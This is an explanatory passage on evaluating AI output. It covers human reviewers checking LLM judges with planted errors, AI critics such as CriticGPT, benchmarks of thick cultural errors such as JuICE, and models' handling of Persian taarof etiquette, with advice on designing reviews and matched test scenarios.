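The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct scores. They noticed excessive praise (51%) more often than excessive criticism (40%). Detection rose with the size of the error, from 29% for a gap of two points to 55% for a gap of four, the largest possible on this scale. In a few of the misses, the expert may have had doubts, because the researchers counted an error as caught only if the expert's agreement was 1 or 2, and counted a neutral 3 as a miss.

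Doubting the judge rarely led the experts to change their own scores. They revised 21% of their ratings where the judge's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. An expert who gave a sound score should keep it after seeing a wrong one from the judge, so these figures don't necessarily show a gap between noticing a problem and acting on it, as Dong and colleagues suggest. But a company that stores only final scores will have no record of the experts' doubts. The researchers could see those doubts because they asked about agreement separately.

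The 44% may be too high for errors that take specialist knowledge to recognise, because Dong and colleagues removed planted errors that an expert could not have verified from the video alone. One biology video contained a real error of this kind. Its narrator said that DNA is copied in the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but the copying happens before the division begins. The LLM judge caught the mistake, while all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

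Planted errors invented for a test may also be easier to spot than errors that arise naturally. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of language models that review code for computer chips, found that artificial bugs hid how often the models missed bugs, and recommends using real defects where possible. Developers can also test human reviewers with real errors, by saving ones that earlier reviewers missed and later checks exposed.

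With these precautions, a developer can use planted errors to measure the two rates it needs to estimate how many real errors its reviewers have missed. Planted errors also show which kinds of error reviewers miss, as the EduPanel results do for praise and criticism.

### AI critics

EduPanel scores videos, but an LLM can also help reviewers by listing possible errors for them to check. A well-known early example of this kind of AI critic is OpenAI's CriticGPT, a 2024 version of GPT-4 for finding mistakes in code. It, too, learned from planted errors. OpenAI's trainers inserted mistakes into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each mistake, and CriticGPT learned to write similar criticisms.

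More recent critics can find many planted errors in long documents. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together the systems found 93, because different systems missed different errors. In all seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. A deletion leaves no wrong sentence to point to, so finding the error requires knowing what should be there.

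Critics did much worse on real errors. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of automated reviewing, describes a 2025 test of models on 91 errors in published papers that the papers' authors had confirmed. No model found more than 21.1% of them, and at best 6.1% of a model's objections matched a confirmed error. Some of the other objections may have been justified, since the authors had not confirmed every fault in their papers. The gap between 21% and 71% also partly reflects different models and fields. But Litvak leaves open how closely the planted errors resemble real ones, so 71% is not a safe estimate of what a critic would find in ordinary work.

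False objections matter as much as missed errors, but Litvak did not count them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists judge the individual criticisms in human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. On a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported criticism, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, against 48.2% for the best-rated human review. In one paper, only GPT-5.2 found that the abstract's claim that there was no protective coating contradicted a figure caption describing one. However, its individual criticisms were correct less often than the human reviewers'.

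The errors were more lopsided in *RTLReviewBench*, where models rarely missed a bug in chip code but routinely rejected correct code. In an invented example, a critic reviews 1,000 designs, 100 of which contain a bug. It flags 95 of the buggy designs and 30% of the 900 sound ones, so 270 of its 365 objections are wrong. If an engineer needs ten minutes to check each objection, the false ones take 45 hours.

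Combining several critics has the same drawback. A reviewer who receives all their objections will see more real errors but also more false alarms. *RTLReviewBench* recommends using different models rather than asking one model repeatedly, and simulating the circuit where they disagree. In its tests, the change that helped most was having the model write out its reasoning before its verdict.

### Reviewers who trust the critic too much

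A critic improves the final review only if people can separate its good objections from its bad ones. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) gives the example of a critic that alleges that test data leaked into a model's training data, although the paper under review documents that the two were kept apart. A person who trusts the critic will repeat the allegation unless they check it against the paper.

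In several experiments cited in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), people who saw a model's answer before forming their own judgement were more likely to agree with it, even when it was demonstrably wrong. As reviewers tire, they can also start to agree out of habit. The problem is probably milder in EduPanel than in an ordinary workplace, because the experts had already watched the videos and committed to a score before they saw the judge's, and they knew the judge could be wrong.

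After the experts read the judge's comments, the average distance between their scores and the reference scores on the unaltered items fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. But the researcher who set the reference scores had also read those comments. Measured against scores from the experts alone, the improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points. The experts were also rating the videos for the second time, and no comparison group rated them twice without the comments, so the improvement may have come from practice.

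A randomised trial at the 2025 ICLR conference, a large machine-learning meeting, was much better designed to show that AI comments change what people do. An AI system gave reviewers feedback on vague comments, misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks in their reviews. Reviewers who received this feedback revised their reports and engaged more with authors' replies. But a reviewer can revise a report without catching more errors, or by adopting a false objection.

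A critic can also mislead reviewers by leaving errors out. A small feasibility study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) suggests that a detailed AI critique influences which issues human supervisors attend to. Reviewers who spend their time on the critic's list have less time for errors that are not on it, such as the omissions that no system found in Litvak's test.

A developer can reduce the risk by having reviewers record a verdict before they see the critic's objections, as the EduPanel experts did. To measure the remaining risk, the developer can plant false objections among the real ones and count how many of the false ones reviewers accept. The developer can also have some reviewers judge the same outputs without the critic, to see whether the real errors the critic helps reviewers catch outnumber the false ones it leads them to report.

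## Cultural errors that local readers recognise

A reviewer with plenty of time and a good AI critic can still miss an error if they don't know the place a text describes. The story set in a Bangladeshi coffee shop comes from *JuICE*, the May 2026 benchmark of LLM judges. In another of its examples, a story set in Indonesia mentions jasmine as one of a city's pleasant smells. Many Indonesians associate the scent with funerals and spirits, so the line gives the scene the wrong mood. A reviewer from elsewhere would see nothing to correct, because jasmine does smell pleasant and the sentence contains no factual error.

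### Thin and thick errors

*JuICE* calls these mistakes thick cultural errors. They concern connotation, fit, tone or missing context, and a local reader recognises them even when every checkable fact is right. Thin errors are mistakes that a reader could find by checking a dictionary or an encyclopedia.

The distinction between thin and thick description comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink is that someone closed one eye, while a thick description includes what the wink meant. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz later used thick description to study cultures, and Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to AI-generated images in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*. In their study, 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India wrote prompts about their own surroundings, judged the resulting images alone and then discussed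 them in workshops of about four hours.

Some objections were to simple errors (incorrectness). Sri Lanka has only one Lotus Tower, so a picture of it is either right or wrong. Other objections required more local knowledge. A Sri Lankan participant noticed that the images never showed beaches, although the country is an island (missingness). An Indian participant recognised a sari as a northern style that passes for "mainstream India" (specificity). A Pakistani participant objected to women in jewellery at the Press Club, where women go to protest (coherence). Another noted that every Pakistani man in the images had a beard, which would have been unremarkable in one image but repeated a Western stereotype across the series (connotation).

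*JuICE* adapts these five dimensions to text and adds two categories for language. It also has an eighth category for logical errors, which are unrelated to culture.

| Category | Kind | Example from *JuICE* |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit linguistic error | Thin | The Indonesian word for soybeans stands where the text means soy milk |
| Cultural inaccuracy | Thin | A text mentions an environmental science degree that the Indonesian university in question doesn't offer |
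| Implicit linguistic error | Thick | A product for Korean students facing an exam carries the English slogan "Nailed It!" |
| Cultural incoherence | Thick | Visitors to an educational garden make traditional snacks, while every other activity there is farming or gardening |
| Cultural specificity error | Thick | A text treats "religious activities" and Islamic study as the same thing, although Indonesia recognises six religions |
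| Cultural connotation error | Thick | The scent of jasmine announces peace |
| Cultural missingness | Thick | A list of Indonesia's minority religions leaves out Catholicism and Confucianism |

The line between thin and thick errors is less clear than the table suggests. Anyone can look up Indonesia's six recognised religions, yet an incomplete list of them counts as a thick error. People who sorted a sample of the errors into categories agreed only moderately with each other (agreement score 0.59). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted most of the dataset and agreed with people about as well (0.56). Comparisons between thick and thin errors are therefore approximate.

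### How people and models marked the texts

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 wrote the texts. The prompts asked for stories, creative ideas and practical advice about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia or Bangladesh, in at most 400 words. The models answered in English and, for the three Asian countries, in the main local language too. That made seven combinations of country and language with 150 responses each, or 1,050 in total. Before the readers saw the responses, another model corrected the grammar so that simple mistakes would not take up all their attention.

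The researchers recruited 44 native speakers, mainly through universities and Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each had spent at least half their life in the country. Two of them independently read each response, highlighted whatever seemed culturally or linguistically wrong, explained why and rated how serious it was. Two LLM judges, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, did the same.

Each native speaker then checked the other's findings and any made by a model. The researchers kept a finding only if everyone who checked it agreed, which left 7,470 errors, or about seven per response.

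### What people found and what the judges found

Thick errors made up 46.5% of the errors that people found, compared with 39.1% of those Gemini 3 Pro found and 24.0% of those GPT-5.1 found. The researchers then tested ten models as judges on the finished dataset. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest F1, at 0.51. No judge detected more than 48% of the errors that people had found.

The judges' detection rates depended heavily on the kind of error. The six best judges found 38% to 69% of the factual inaccuracies, but only 19% to 31% of the cases of missing context. The AI critics in Litvak's test of psychology papers had the same difficulty with deleted information.

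A developer who looked only at accuracy could easily overlook this weakness. In a second test, the judges had to decide whether a sentence contained an error. Claude Opus 4.7 judged 85% of the sentences correctly but found only 24% of the faulty ones. Most sentences had no error, so a judge that approved nearly everything would usually be right.

One native speaker working alone found about a quarter of the errors in the dataset, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55%, so the results don't show that native speakers find more errors than models. A speaker marked an average of 2.3 errors per response, and a second speaker confirmed about three quarters of them, which leaves roughly 1.7 of the dataset's seven errors per response. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an advantage, because an earlier Gemini model had supplied many of the errors in the dataset.

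The thick-error shares also depend on how many other errors each evaluator found. Gemini 3 Pro marked 4.9 errors per response, and the speakers confirmed most of them. Even with a thick-error share of 39.1%, it probably found about twice as many confirmed thick errors as one native speaker did. Its share is lower because it also found many language mistakes and factual errors. Local readers still find errors that the judges mostly miss. A developer who replaced these readers with an LLM judge would lose more than half of those errors, even though the total number of reported errors would rise.

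*JuICE* does not report how many errors only a model found, but its other figures allow an estimate. The two speakers found at most about 3,600 of the confirmed errors, and that assumes they never marked the same one. The models alone must therefore have found at least about 3,800, just over half of the dataset. Native speakers missed these errors when reading but accepted them once a model had pointed them out.

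It is also unclear how many errors both speakers would have found independently, which a developer would need to know to estimate how many they both missed. The second speaker confirmed between 64% of the first speaker's findings (for the American texts) and 87% (for the Bengali texts), but recognising an error that someone else has highlighted is easier than finding it unaided.

The speakers agreed with the models' findings 84% to 93% of the time, more often than they agreed with each other's. The models may have flagged more errors that nobody disputes, such as a wrong word. Some speakers may also have accepted confident written explanations too readily, as people did in the experiments on trust in AI critics. If so, some of the model findings in the dataset are not errors.

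The share of thick errors in the speakers' findings also varied between countries, from 36.1% for the Bengali texts to 69.7% for the American ones. The researchers suggest that obvious language mistakes may have distracted the Bengali readers from subtler problems. However, many language mistakes would lower the share of thick errors even if readers found every thick error. By a rough count, a speaker found about one confirmed thick error per response in both the Bengali and American texts, which gives little support to the researchers' explanation.

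### Why checking facts is not enough

Checking claims against Wikipedia or Google Search detected cultural errors less well than any of the ten LLM judges did. The researchers had a model extract 15,134 cultural claims from the responses, such as the claim that lentil soup is a common breakfast in Bangladesh. The model then checked the claims, using Wikipedia in one version and Google in the other. The F1 was 0.20 with Wikipedia and 0.12 with Google. The Wikipedia version raised many false alarms because Wikipedia had no evidence for most of the claims, while the Google version missed many errors because Google had some evidence for most of them.

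Native speakers had confirmed an error in each of 2,122 sentences containing a claim that Google Search supported. One response correctly explained the Korean concept of *han* as a shared feeling of grief and sorrow, but used it in a description of funerals as though it meant mourning for the dead, when it is a much broader historical feeling. A fact-checker that looks up the definition will approve the sentence.

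Checking responses against known customs also missed errors. One response about Korean desserts correctly included the documented custom that Koreans often eat sweet garlic bread. But it also said that bakeries sometimes put black garlic in chocolate truffles or ice cream, which Korean readers did not recognise as something Korean bakeries sell. Responses that matched the relevant custom still contained 6.1 errors on average, compared with 8.6 in those that did not.

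In *ExCAM*, Leiter, Song and colleagues (2026) trained judge models to find and explain cultural errors. The best one reached almost 80% accuracy on a balanced test set, well ahead of GPT-5. But the errors in this test were planted rather than found by local readers. Many were wrong answers from existing quizzes, for example that Christmas is the most important family holiday in China, and a language model invented the rest on request. A model is likely to recognise the sort of error that a model can invent, so we can infer little from the 80% about how many real thick errors the trained judge would catch.

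A judge can also flag the right passage for the wrong reason. In *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged translations of Russian texts that contained memes. It flagged culturally loaded passages, but few of its complaints matched the difficulty that experts had identified, and most were unnecessarily harsh. A smaller OpenAI model made this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the experts' own verdict would be.

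This affects the *JuICE* scores, because a judge gets credit when the words it flags overlap sufficiently with a confirmed error, whatever reason it gives. The researchers compared this rule with a model's verdicts on whether the judge's explanation and the one for the confirmed error described the same problem, and the two methods agreed well but not perfectly. Some of the credited detections therefore probably flag the right words for the wrong reason, and a developer who acted on the judge's explanation in such a case would correct the wrong thing.

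### Describing thick errors to the judge

The researchers also tested whether a judge does better when its prompt explains what to look for. They gave Gemma 4, an open model from Google, the definitions of the seven categories and sample paragraphs with errors marked. Its detection rate rose from 34.0% to 38.5%, while its precision fell from 59.8% to 52.1%. F1 rose from 0.431 to 0.441, less than it varied between runs with differently worded prompts.

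For every 100 confirmed errors in the texts, Gemma 4 found about 34 without this help and 39 with it. The number of flags that matched no confirmed error rose from about 23 to 35. Somebody therefore has to read about 12 more of these unmatched flags to catch about five more errors, although some of the extra flags may be justified.

The guidance helped more with thick errors than with thin ones. When the prompt contained only examples of thin errors, Gemma 4 found fewer errors in four of the five thick categories. Guidance raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate for thick cultural errors by an average of 12 points, but the model's overall F1 fell slightly. The researchers ran each version of this second test only once.

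The longer prompt is useful if a local reader will check the flags, but much less useful if the judge's score goes straight into a report or a reward signal. It also can't supply knowledge that the model lacks, so a model that doesn't know what jasmine means in Java won't learn it from a definition of connotation.

### Disagreement within a country

*JuICE* assumes that two people can say what is wrong with a text about their country. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, criticise this assumption in a review of 20 earlier cultural benchmarks. They describe six recurring flaws:

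- data from online platforms whose users are mostly urban and Western
- countries treated as cultures
- a few annotators standing for a whole group
- moral questions reduced to survey scales
- assumed agreement where people disagree
- questions stripped of their context

Their table marks 16 benchmarks for relying on a few annotators and six for treating countries as cultures. These counts are rough, because the table has 21 rows, not 20, and contradicts the text in places. The researchers also chose the benchmarks by hand and don't claim the sample is representative. The review is more useful as a list of questions to ask about any cultural benchmark. *JuICE* avoids some of the flaws, since its readers judged whole texts and explained their objections in their own words, but it shares others.

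Treating a country as a single culture is a problem because people from the same country may not share the same cultural knowledge. According to the note on jasmine in *JuICE*, the flower's association with spirits is especially Javanese, so an Indonesian from another island might not share it. In a workshop that Qadri and colleagues held in Pakistan, one participant described ten days of celebrations in Skardu for the holiday Nauroz, including egg-cracking contests. Another had never heard of Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi. Both are Pakistani, but only the first could review a story about Nauroz.

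The rule that everyone must agree also removes errors that only some local people perceive. Suppose that 30% of a country's residents would object to a passage. If a developer picks two residents at random, the chance that at least one objects is 51%, but the chance that both object is only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, so a dataset that requires agreement will usually omit the passage. Among the American speakers, one reader was unconvinced by more than a third of the other's findings. Some of those findings were surely mistakes, but others may have been errors that only some groups of Americans notice.

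Other studies suggest that much of this disagreement isn't due to carelessness. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether answers suit Arab readers, three annotators rated each of 9,738 items. About a quarter of the pairs of ratings for the same item differed by more than one point. The researchers examined the 50 items with the widest disagreement, each of which had received both a 1 and a 5. In almost all of them, both annotators gave a coherent reason. Most often, one wanted the answer to take an explicit Arab-Islamic position and the other wanted an even-handed account.

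In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), pairs of native speakers also agreed only moderately on how culturally sensitive test items were, with an agreement score of 0.50. In *CulturalFrames* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, annotators sometimes noticed entirely different problems in the same picture, so their combined comments covered more problems than either person's alone.

*Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a benchmark of safety and cultural appropriateness, reports much higher agreement, with scores of at least 0.91 for Bangladesh and Singapore. But people with similar backgrounds agree easily, so a high score is reassuring only if the annotators differ in ways that matter locally.

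The readers in *JuICE* were often similar in age and gender. Thirteen of the 14 Bangladeshis were men, and ten were 24 or younger. Nine of the ten Koreans were women, and eight were 24 or younger. Only the American group included anyone over 44. The researchers acknowledge that older or less educated people may notice different errors. Age matters because customs change. An Indian participant told Qadri and colleagues that her mother and grandmother had covered their heads, but that she no longer saw women in Punjabi villages do so.

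Most of these objections imply that *JuICE* contains too few errors, because it omits those that only a minority or an older generation would recognise. They weaken its precision figures more than the finding that judges miss many thick errors, because at least two local people confirmed each missed error. A few of the confirmed errors are still debatable. In one story, a football fan in a Seoul sports bar holds a soda. The dataset counts this as a failure to mention that Koreans normally drink beer with fried chicken during big matches, but some Koreans don't drink alcohol.

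### Recruiting and instructing local reviewers

To find these errors, a developer must first decide which readers it needs, and choosing them by country alone is too coarse. For *TALES*, Bhagat, Dave and colleagues (2025) recruited 108 annotators from 71 regions of India, who between them spoke 14 languages. They found misrepresentations in 88% of the stories that six models had written about Indian life. These errors were more common in languages with less training data and in stories set on the edges of cities. Ten English-speaking graduates from Delhi would probably have found misrepresentations in fewer of the stories.

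Few companies can recruit from 71 regions for every product, so they need to know which differences matter most. Qadri and colleagues asked local research partners, because the answer changes from place to place. Hindus, for example, are a minority in Pakistan and Sri Lanka but not in India. A participant from Kashmir said that models add women in hijabs to make pictures more diverse, while in Kashmir, where most people are Muslim, a diverse picture would also show women without hijabs.

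Nationality alone is a poor test of how well someone knows a culture, since a person with a Korean passport may have left Korea at the age of three. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025), a benchmark of conversational style, used Prolific's nationality filter but also asked annotators to describe their background and name the culture they knew best. *JuICE* required people to have lived in the country for at least half their lives. Someone who meets that requirement may have left 20 years ago, so a developer should also ask when the person last lived there.

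The instructions affect which errors readers report. Asking people whether a text represents their country invites them to speak for millions of others. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* instead asked annotators to think of the culture they grew up in, which they can speak about. The *JuICE* readers highlighted passages and explained their objections without seeing the list of categories, so they were not steered towards particular errors. Readers cannot highlight an omission, however, so a separate question, such as "What would you expect to find in this text that is missing?", would help. Reviewers of chat answers would also have to judge politeness, which depends on who is talking to whom.

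Reviewers also need a way to express doubt. *Pluralis v0.1* offers three verdicts (appropriate, inappropriate and unsure) and requires a reason for "unsure". A required reason makes a verdict easier to check, but some people will drop a valid objection if they can't justify it. Participants in the workshops sometimes knew an image was wrong but could say only that "there's a vibe". A developer could accept an objection like this without a reason and ask a second person from the same place to try to explain it.

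Reviewers should give their verdicts separately before they discuss them, because discussion can change them. In the workshops, discussion filled gaps in knowledge, such as how other regions celebrate a holiday, but it did not always settle what a picture ought to show. Some Pakistani participants wanted images of modern women to counter the stereotype of a backward country, while others thought traditional dress was truer to most women's lives. AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend that benchmarks record such disputes instead of replacing them with a majority vote. To do this, developers should store each verdict with its reason and the reviewer's background. If only the reviewers from Skardu object to a story about Nauroz in Skardu, their objection should count for more than everyone else's approval.

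This work is slow, though individual judgments can be inexpensive. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* paid its annotators $20 an hour, and they took 42 minutes on average. Workshops take far more time, so they make most sense for developing the instructions and for cases that reviewers keep disagreeing about. LLM judges do best at finding wrong words and false facts, so they can take over part of that search. Local reviewers should still read each text before they see the judge's list.

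## Polite answers that break local rules of conduct

A model can make a thick cultural error through what it does in a conversation, such as accepting an offer it should have refused. Models make many such errors with taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness, because people often make offers and refusals they don't mean literally.

*We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a taxi ride in Iran. At the end of the ride, the driver tells the passenger, "Be my guest this time." The driver makes the offer as a sign of respect and expects the passenger to insist on paying. An Iranian passenger says they couldn't possibly accept and asks to pay. The driver may decline again, but takes the money when the passenger insists. A visitor who thanks the driver warmly and gets out is polite by the standards of many other countries, but to an Iranian, the visitor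 has been rude and has also left without paying. Iranian Tours, a tour operator, warns that an unpaid driver will be disappointed.

The right reply depends on who offers what to whom. An employee whose boss offers coffee should decline at first. A chief executive whose employee has brought a traditional tea to a meeting should accept it, because a refusal could seem disrespectful. Cultural Atlas' *Iranian Culture*, an online guide, advises dinner guests to protest politely each time the host offers another serving, then accept.

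### How well models handle taarof

Sadr and colleagues identified 30 types of taarof in 15 academic and cultural sources and wrote short role-play scenarios about them. GPT-4 then wrote two variations of each scenario, bringing the total to 450. This total fits 150 original scenarios, the number the paper gives in one place, but not the 100 it gives in another. Five native Persian speakers with backgrounds in language technology, linguistics and social science reviewed all the scenarios and the expected replies. About 70% of the scenarios call for taarof, and in the rest it would be out of place, as with the employee's tea.

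Each model read a scenario and wrote the next line of the conversation, and GPT-4 judged whether that line met the expectation. GPT-4 was given the expected reply, so the task did not require knowledge of Iranian customs, whereas the LLM judges in *JuICE* had to find cultural errors unaided. GPT-4 agreed with human labels on 94% of 50 sampled replies.

The five models were GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, a small version of Meta's Llama 3, and Dorna, a Llama 3 model further trained on Persian text. The researchers also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people in three equal groups. One group was heritage speakers, who learned Persian from their families while growing up abroad.

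| | Replies that met the expectation, taarof called for | Replies that met the expectation, taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Five models (range) | 34–42% | 76–93% |
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| People with no Iranian background | 42.3% | 81.8% |

The comparison is rough, because the groups were small and the models answered all 450 scenarios. Native speakers also didn't give the expected reply in almost a fifth of the cases that called for taarof, so some of the models' "wrong" replies may be what an Iranian would say. Neither point is nearly enough to explain a gap of 40 points or more.

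The models' scores were similar to those of people with no Iranian background. Reviewers from this group would often have given the same reply as the model, so they would have no reason to flag it. They might also object to a correct reply. In one scenario, a host pressed chocolate on a guest and said, "I won't take no for an answer". A participant with no Iranian background replied, "Excuse me? I said no!", although the host was only being hospitable.

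The models did best in scenarios about gifts and worst in those about requests and compliments. Sadr and colleagues suggest that gifts were easier because Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also include an initial refusal, so the models had probably seen the custom more often in training.

### Why a politeness score misses these errors

To find out whether an ordinary politeness test would catch the errors, the researchers ran Llama 3's replies through Polite Guard, an Intel classifier that sorts text into four levels of politeness. It rated 84.5% of the replies polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met the Iranian expectation. In one scenario, the model played a student whose classmate praised their handwriting. It answered that it had been practising a lot, when it should have played down the compliment. In another, the model played a parent whose hands were full, and it immediately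 accepted a friend's offer to watch the child.

If the classifier were used as a reviewer, it would approve at least 73% of the wrong replies. It rated 84.5% of all replies as polite, but only 41.7% were correct, so at least 42.8% of all replies were wrong and still rated polite. Wrong replies made up 58.3% of the total. Training a model to raise its politeness score would not help much either, because a reply can become more polite and still break the local rule, as when a passenger thanks the driver more warmly but doesn't pay.

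### Persian prompts and further training

All five models did better when Sadr and colleagues translated the scenarios that call for taarof into Persian. GPT-4o gained 33.1 percentage points, DeepSeek V3 gained 32.0 (from 36.6% to 68.6%) and Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 25.2, while Llama 3 gained only 12.8 and Dorna 11.0. The language of the prompt affected the three larger models much more than naming the country did, since removing "in Iran" from the English prompts made little difference to them. A developer who tests only in Persian could therefore miss failures that Iranians encounter when they write in English.

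Llama 3 also improved with examples. On a separate set of test scenarios, it met the expectation in 37.2% of those that called for taarof. Putting 12 examples in the prompt raised this to 57.6%, and supervised fine-tuning on appropriate replies raised it to 59.0%. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of good and bad replies to the same scenario, raised it the most, to 79.5%, close to the native speakers' 81.8%. The model's score on scenarios that did not call for taarof also rose, from 63.0% to 70.4%, so it had not simply started using taarof everywhere.

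These gains are less certain than they look. The test set had 105 scenarios but only about 35 distinct situations, because it included each original scenario along with its two variations. The rise from 63.0% to 70.4% is two more correct replies out of 27. The training scenarios probably covered many of the same types of taarof as the test, so the result is better evidence of applying a practised rule to a new situation than of recognising an unfamiliar custom.

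GPT-4 also accepted some odd replies. In one scenario, a friend offers to buy popcorn at a cinema. The trained model correctly insisted on paying, but explained that the friend was "a guest in our home". A judge that checks only whether the model insists on paying will approve this reply, even though a local reader would probably find it strange.

Training on more Persian text does not seem to be enough by itself. Dorna did slightly worse than Llama 3 in the scenarios that called for taarof (40.7% against 41.7%). *TARAZ* (2026) tested 15 models with short-answer questions about Iranian culture and found that those fine-tuned on Persian did much worse than the others.

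### What newer models know about local norms

The models in the taarof study are old, and it is unclear how well their successors would do. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still relies on the 2025 results.

The closest recent evidence concerns everyday norms in general. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours were in each of 10 situations. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average ratings.

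The models estimated differences between societies that were less than half as large as the real ones. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. Their average correlation with the survey was between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. The models did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States.

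Using local languages helped here too, but only modestly. None of the models reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in English or Arabic, although people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. Estimating a survey average is a different task from answering a taxi driver, so these results don't show how a current model would handle taarof, but they are a reason not to assume that newer models have solved the problem.

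### GPT-4o as a judge of 512 conversations

A model might still recognise a breach of etiquette in other people's conversations. Weng, Alzughbi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strangers in a new culture see only what they know* with eight short exchanges set at school or work. Four contained what the researchers considered a cross-cultural violation, and the other four were harmless versions of the same exchanges. In one violation, someone says there may be a mistake in their contract, and the other person replies that they trust the human resources supervisor and won't question the work. In the harmless version, the other person promises to have someone look at it.

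The researchers wrote 64 versions of each exchange, varying the age group, gender and nationality of both people, which made 512 in total. GPT-4o had to say in one word whether a violation had occurred. It flagged 92 of the 256 violations, a detection rate of 36%, and only one of the 256 harmless exchanges. (The paper's "specificity" of 98.92% is really the precision, 92 out of 93.)

Detection depended heavily on the type of violation. GPT-4o found 67% of violations involving power distance (how far a culture accepts unequal power) but only 5% of those involving uncertainty avoidance (a culture's preference for rules and stability over ambiguity).

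The share of violations that GPT-4o flagged varied with the two people's ages and genders, which should have made no difference. It flagged 47% when both people were aged 40 to 59, but 25% when a younger person wrote first and an older one replied. It flagged 47% when both were men, 34% when both were women and 31% when one was a man and the other a woman. Each combination contained the same exchanges equally often, so differences in wording cannot explain these gaps.

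Personal details may also have made detection worse overall. GPT-4o flagged the contract exchange in 19 of 20 runs without details about the two people, but in only 38 of 64 versions with such details.

The findings about nationality are harder to interpret. Weng and colleagues point out that GPT-4o never flagged a violation in exchanges between an Indian and a Mexican. But these pairs appeared only in the exchanges about uncertainty avoidance, where it missed almost all violations. At its average rate for those exchanges, it would have flagged one or two of the 32 cases, so flagging none is weak evidence of a bias against this pairing.

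The reference answers are also open to dispute. The researchers chose nationalities using the psychologist Geert Hofstede's country scores, and they did not ask people from the four countries to confirm that the exchanges would cause offence. In one supposed violation, a colleague says that an idea is at an early stage and that the other person shouldn't worry so much. Some Germans or Mexicans might not mind this, in which case GPT-4o was right not to flag it. This doubt doesn't affect the findings on age and gender, because the same exchange should get the same verdict whatever the speakers' age or gender.

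### Turning a norm into a test

The scenarios from Sadr and colleagues specify the setting, the user's and model's roles, some background, the user's opening line and the expected reply. A developer can add a matched scenario that differs only in the detail that makes the norm apply. An invented pair based on the taxi ride might look like this.

| | Norm applies | Norm does not apply |
|---|---|---|
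| Setting | A taxi in Tehran at the end of a ride | The same |
| Roles | The user is the driver and the model is the passenger | The same |
| Background | The passenger has not paid | The passenger's employer paid in advance |
| Opening line | "You don't owe me anything." | The same |
| Expected reply | Insist on paying | Thank the driver and leave |

The prompt should not state the norm, because models tend to follow whatever norm they read there. *The Culture Within* (2026) gave models scenarios with a false norm. When the prompt did not name the country, Llama and Gemma models resisted the false norm in only 28.4% and 25.7% of their answers. Naming the country did not help any of the three models tested, and two of them followed the false norm more often.

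Without the matched scenario, a model can pass a test by applying a stereotype. A model that treats every Iranian offer as insincere would pass the first half of the taxi pair and fail the second. An uneven mix of scenarios can also inflate the overall score. In the taarof benchmark, a model that performed taarof perfectly but used it in every situation would score about 70%, above the best tested model's 56.2%. Developers should report scores for the two kinds of scenario separately, or count a pair as passed only if the model gets both halves right.

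*Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) tests seven models on pairs of scenarios about 81 Iranian customs. Someone follows the custom in one scenario and breaks it in the other. In one pair, younger relatives either stand up when an elderly aunt enters or greet her from their seats. Google's Gemma 3 correctly accepted 92% of the scenarios where people followed the custom, the best score of the seven, but recognised only 31% of the breaches. Llama 3.1 accepted only 63% of the first kind but recognised 73% of the breaches, which gave it the best average over both. A test without the breaches would therefore have ranked Gemma 3 first. All seven were small open models, and the researchers wrote the questions from their own experience without a wider check by other Iranians.

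A model can also give the expected reply for a stereotyped reason, and a matched scenario may not reveal this. In the taarof study, a female co-worker offers to share her lunch. GPT-4o declined, as it should at first, but said that sharing food would be inappropriate "given our genders". To look for such stereotyping, Sadr and colleagues wrote 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in gender. GPT-4o met the expectation in 43.6% of cases with a woman and 30.9% with a man, although the expected reply was the same. The model's explanations suggest that stereotypes account for at least part of the difference, though some studies find that Iranians use more taarof with women.

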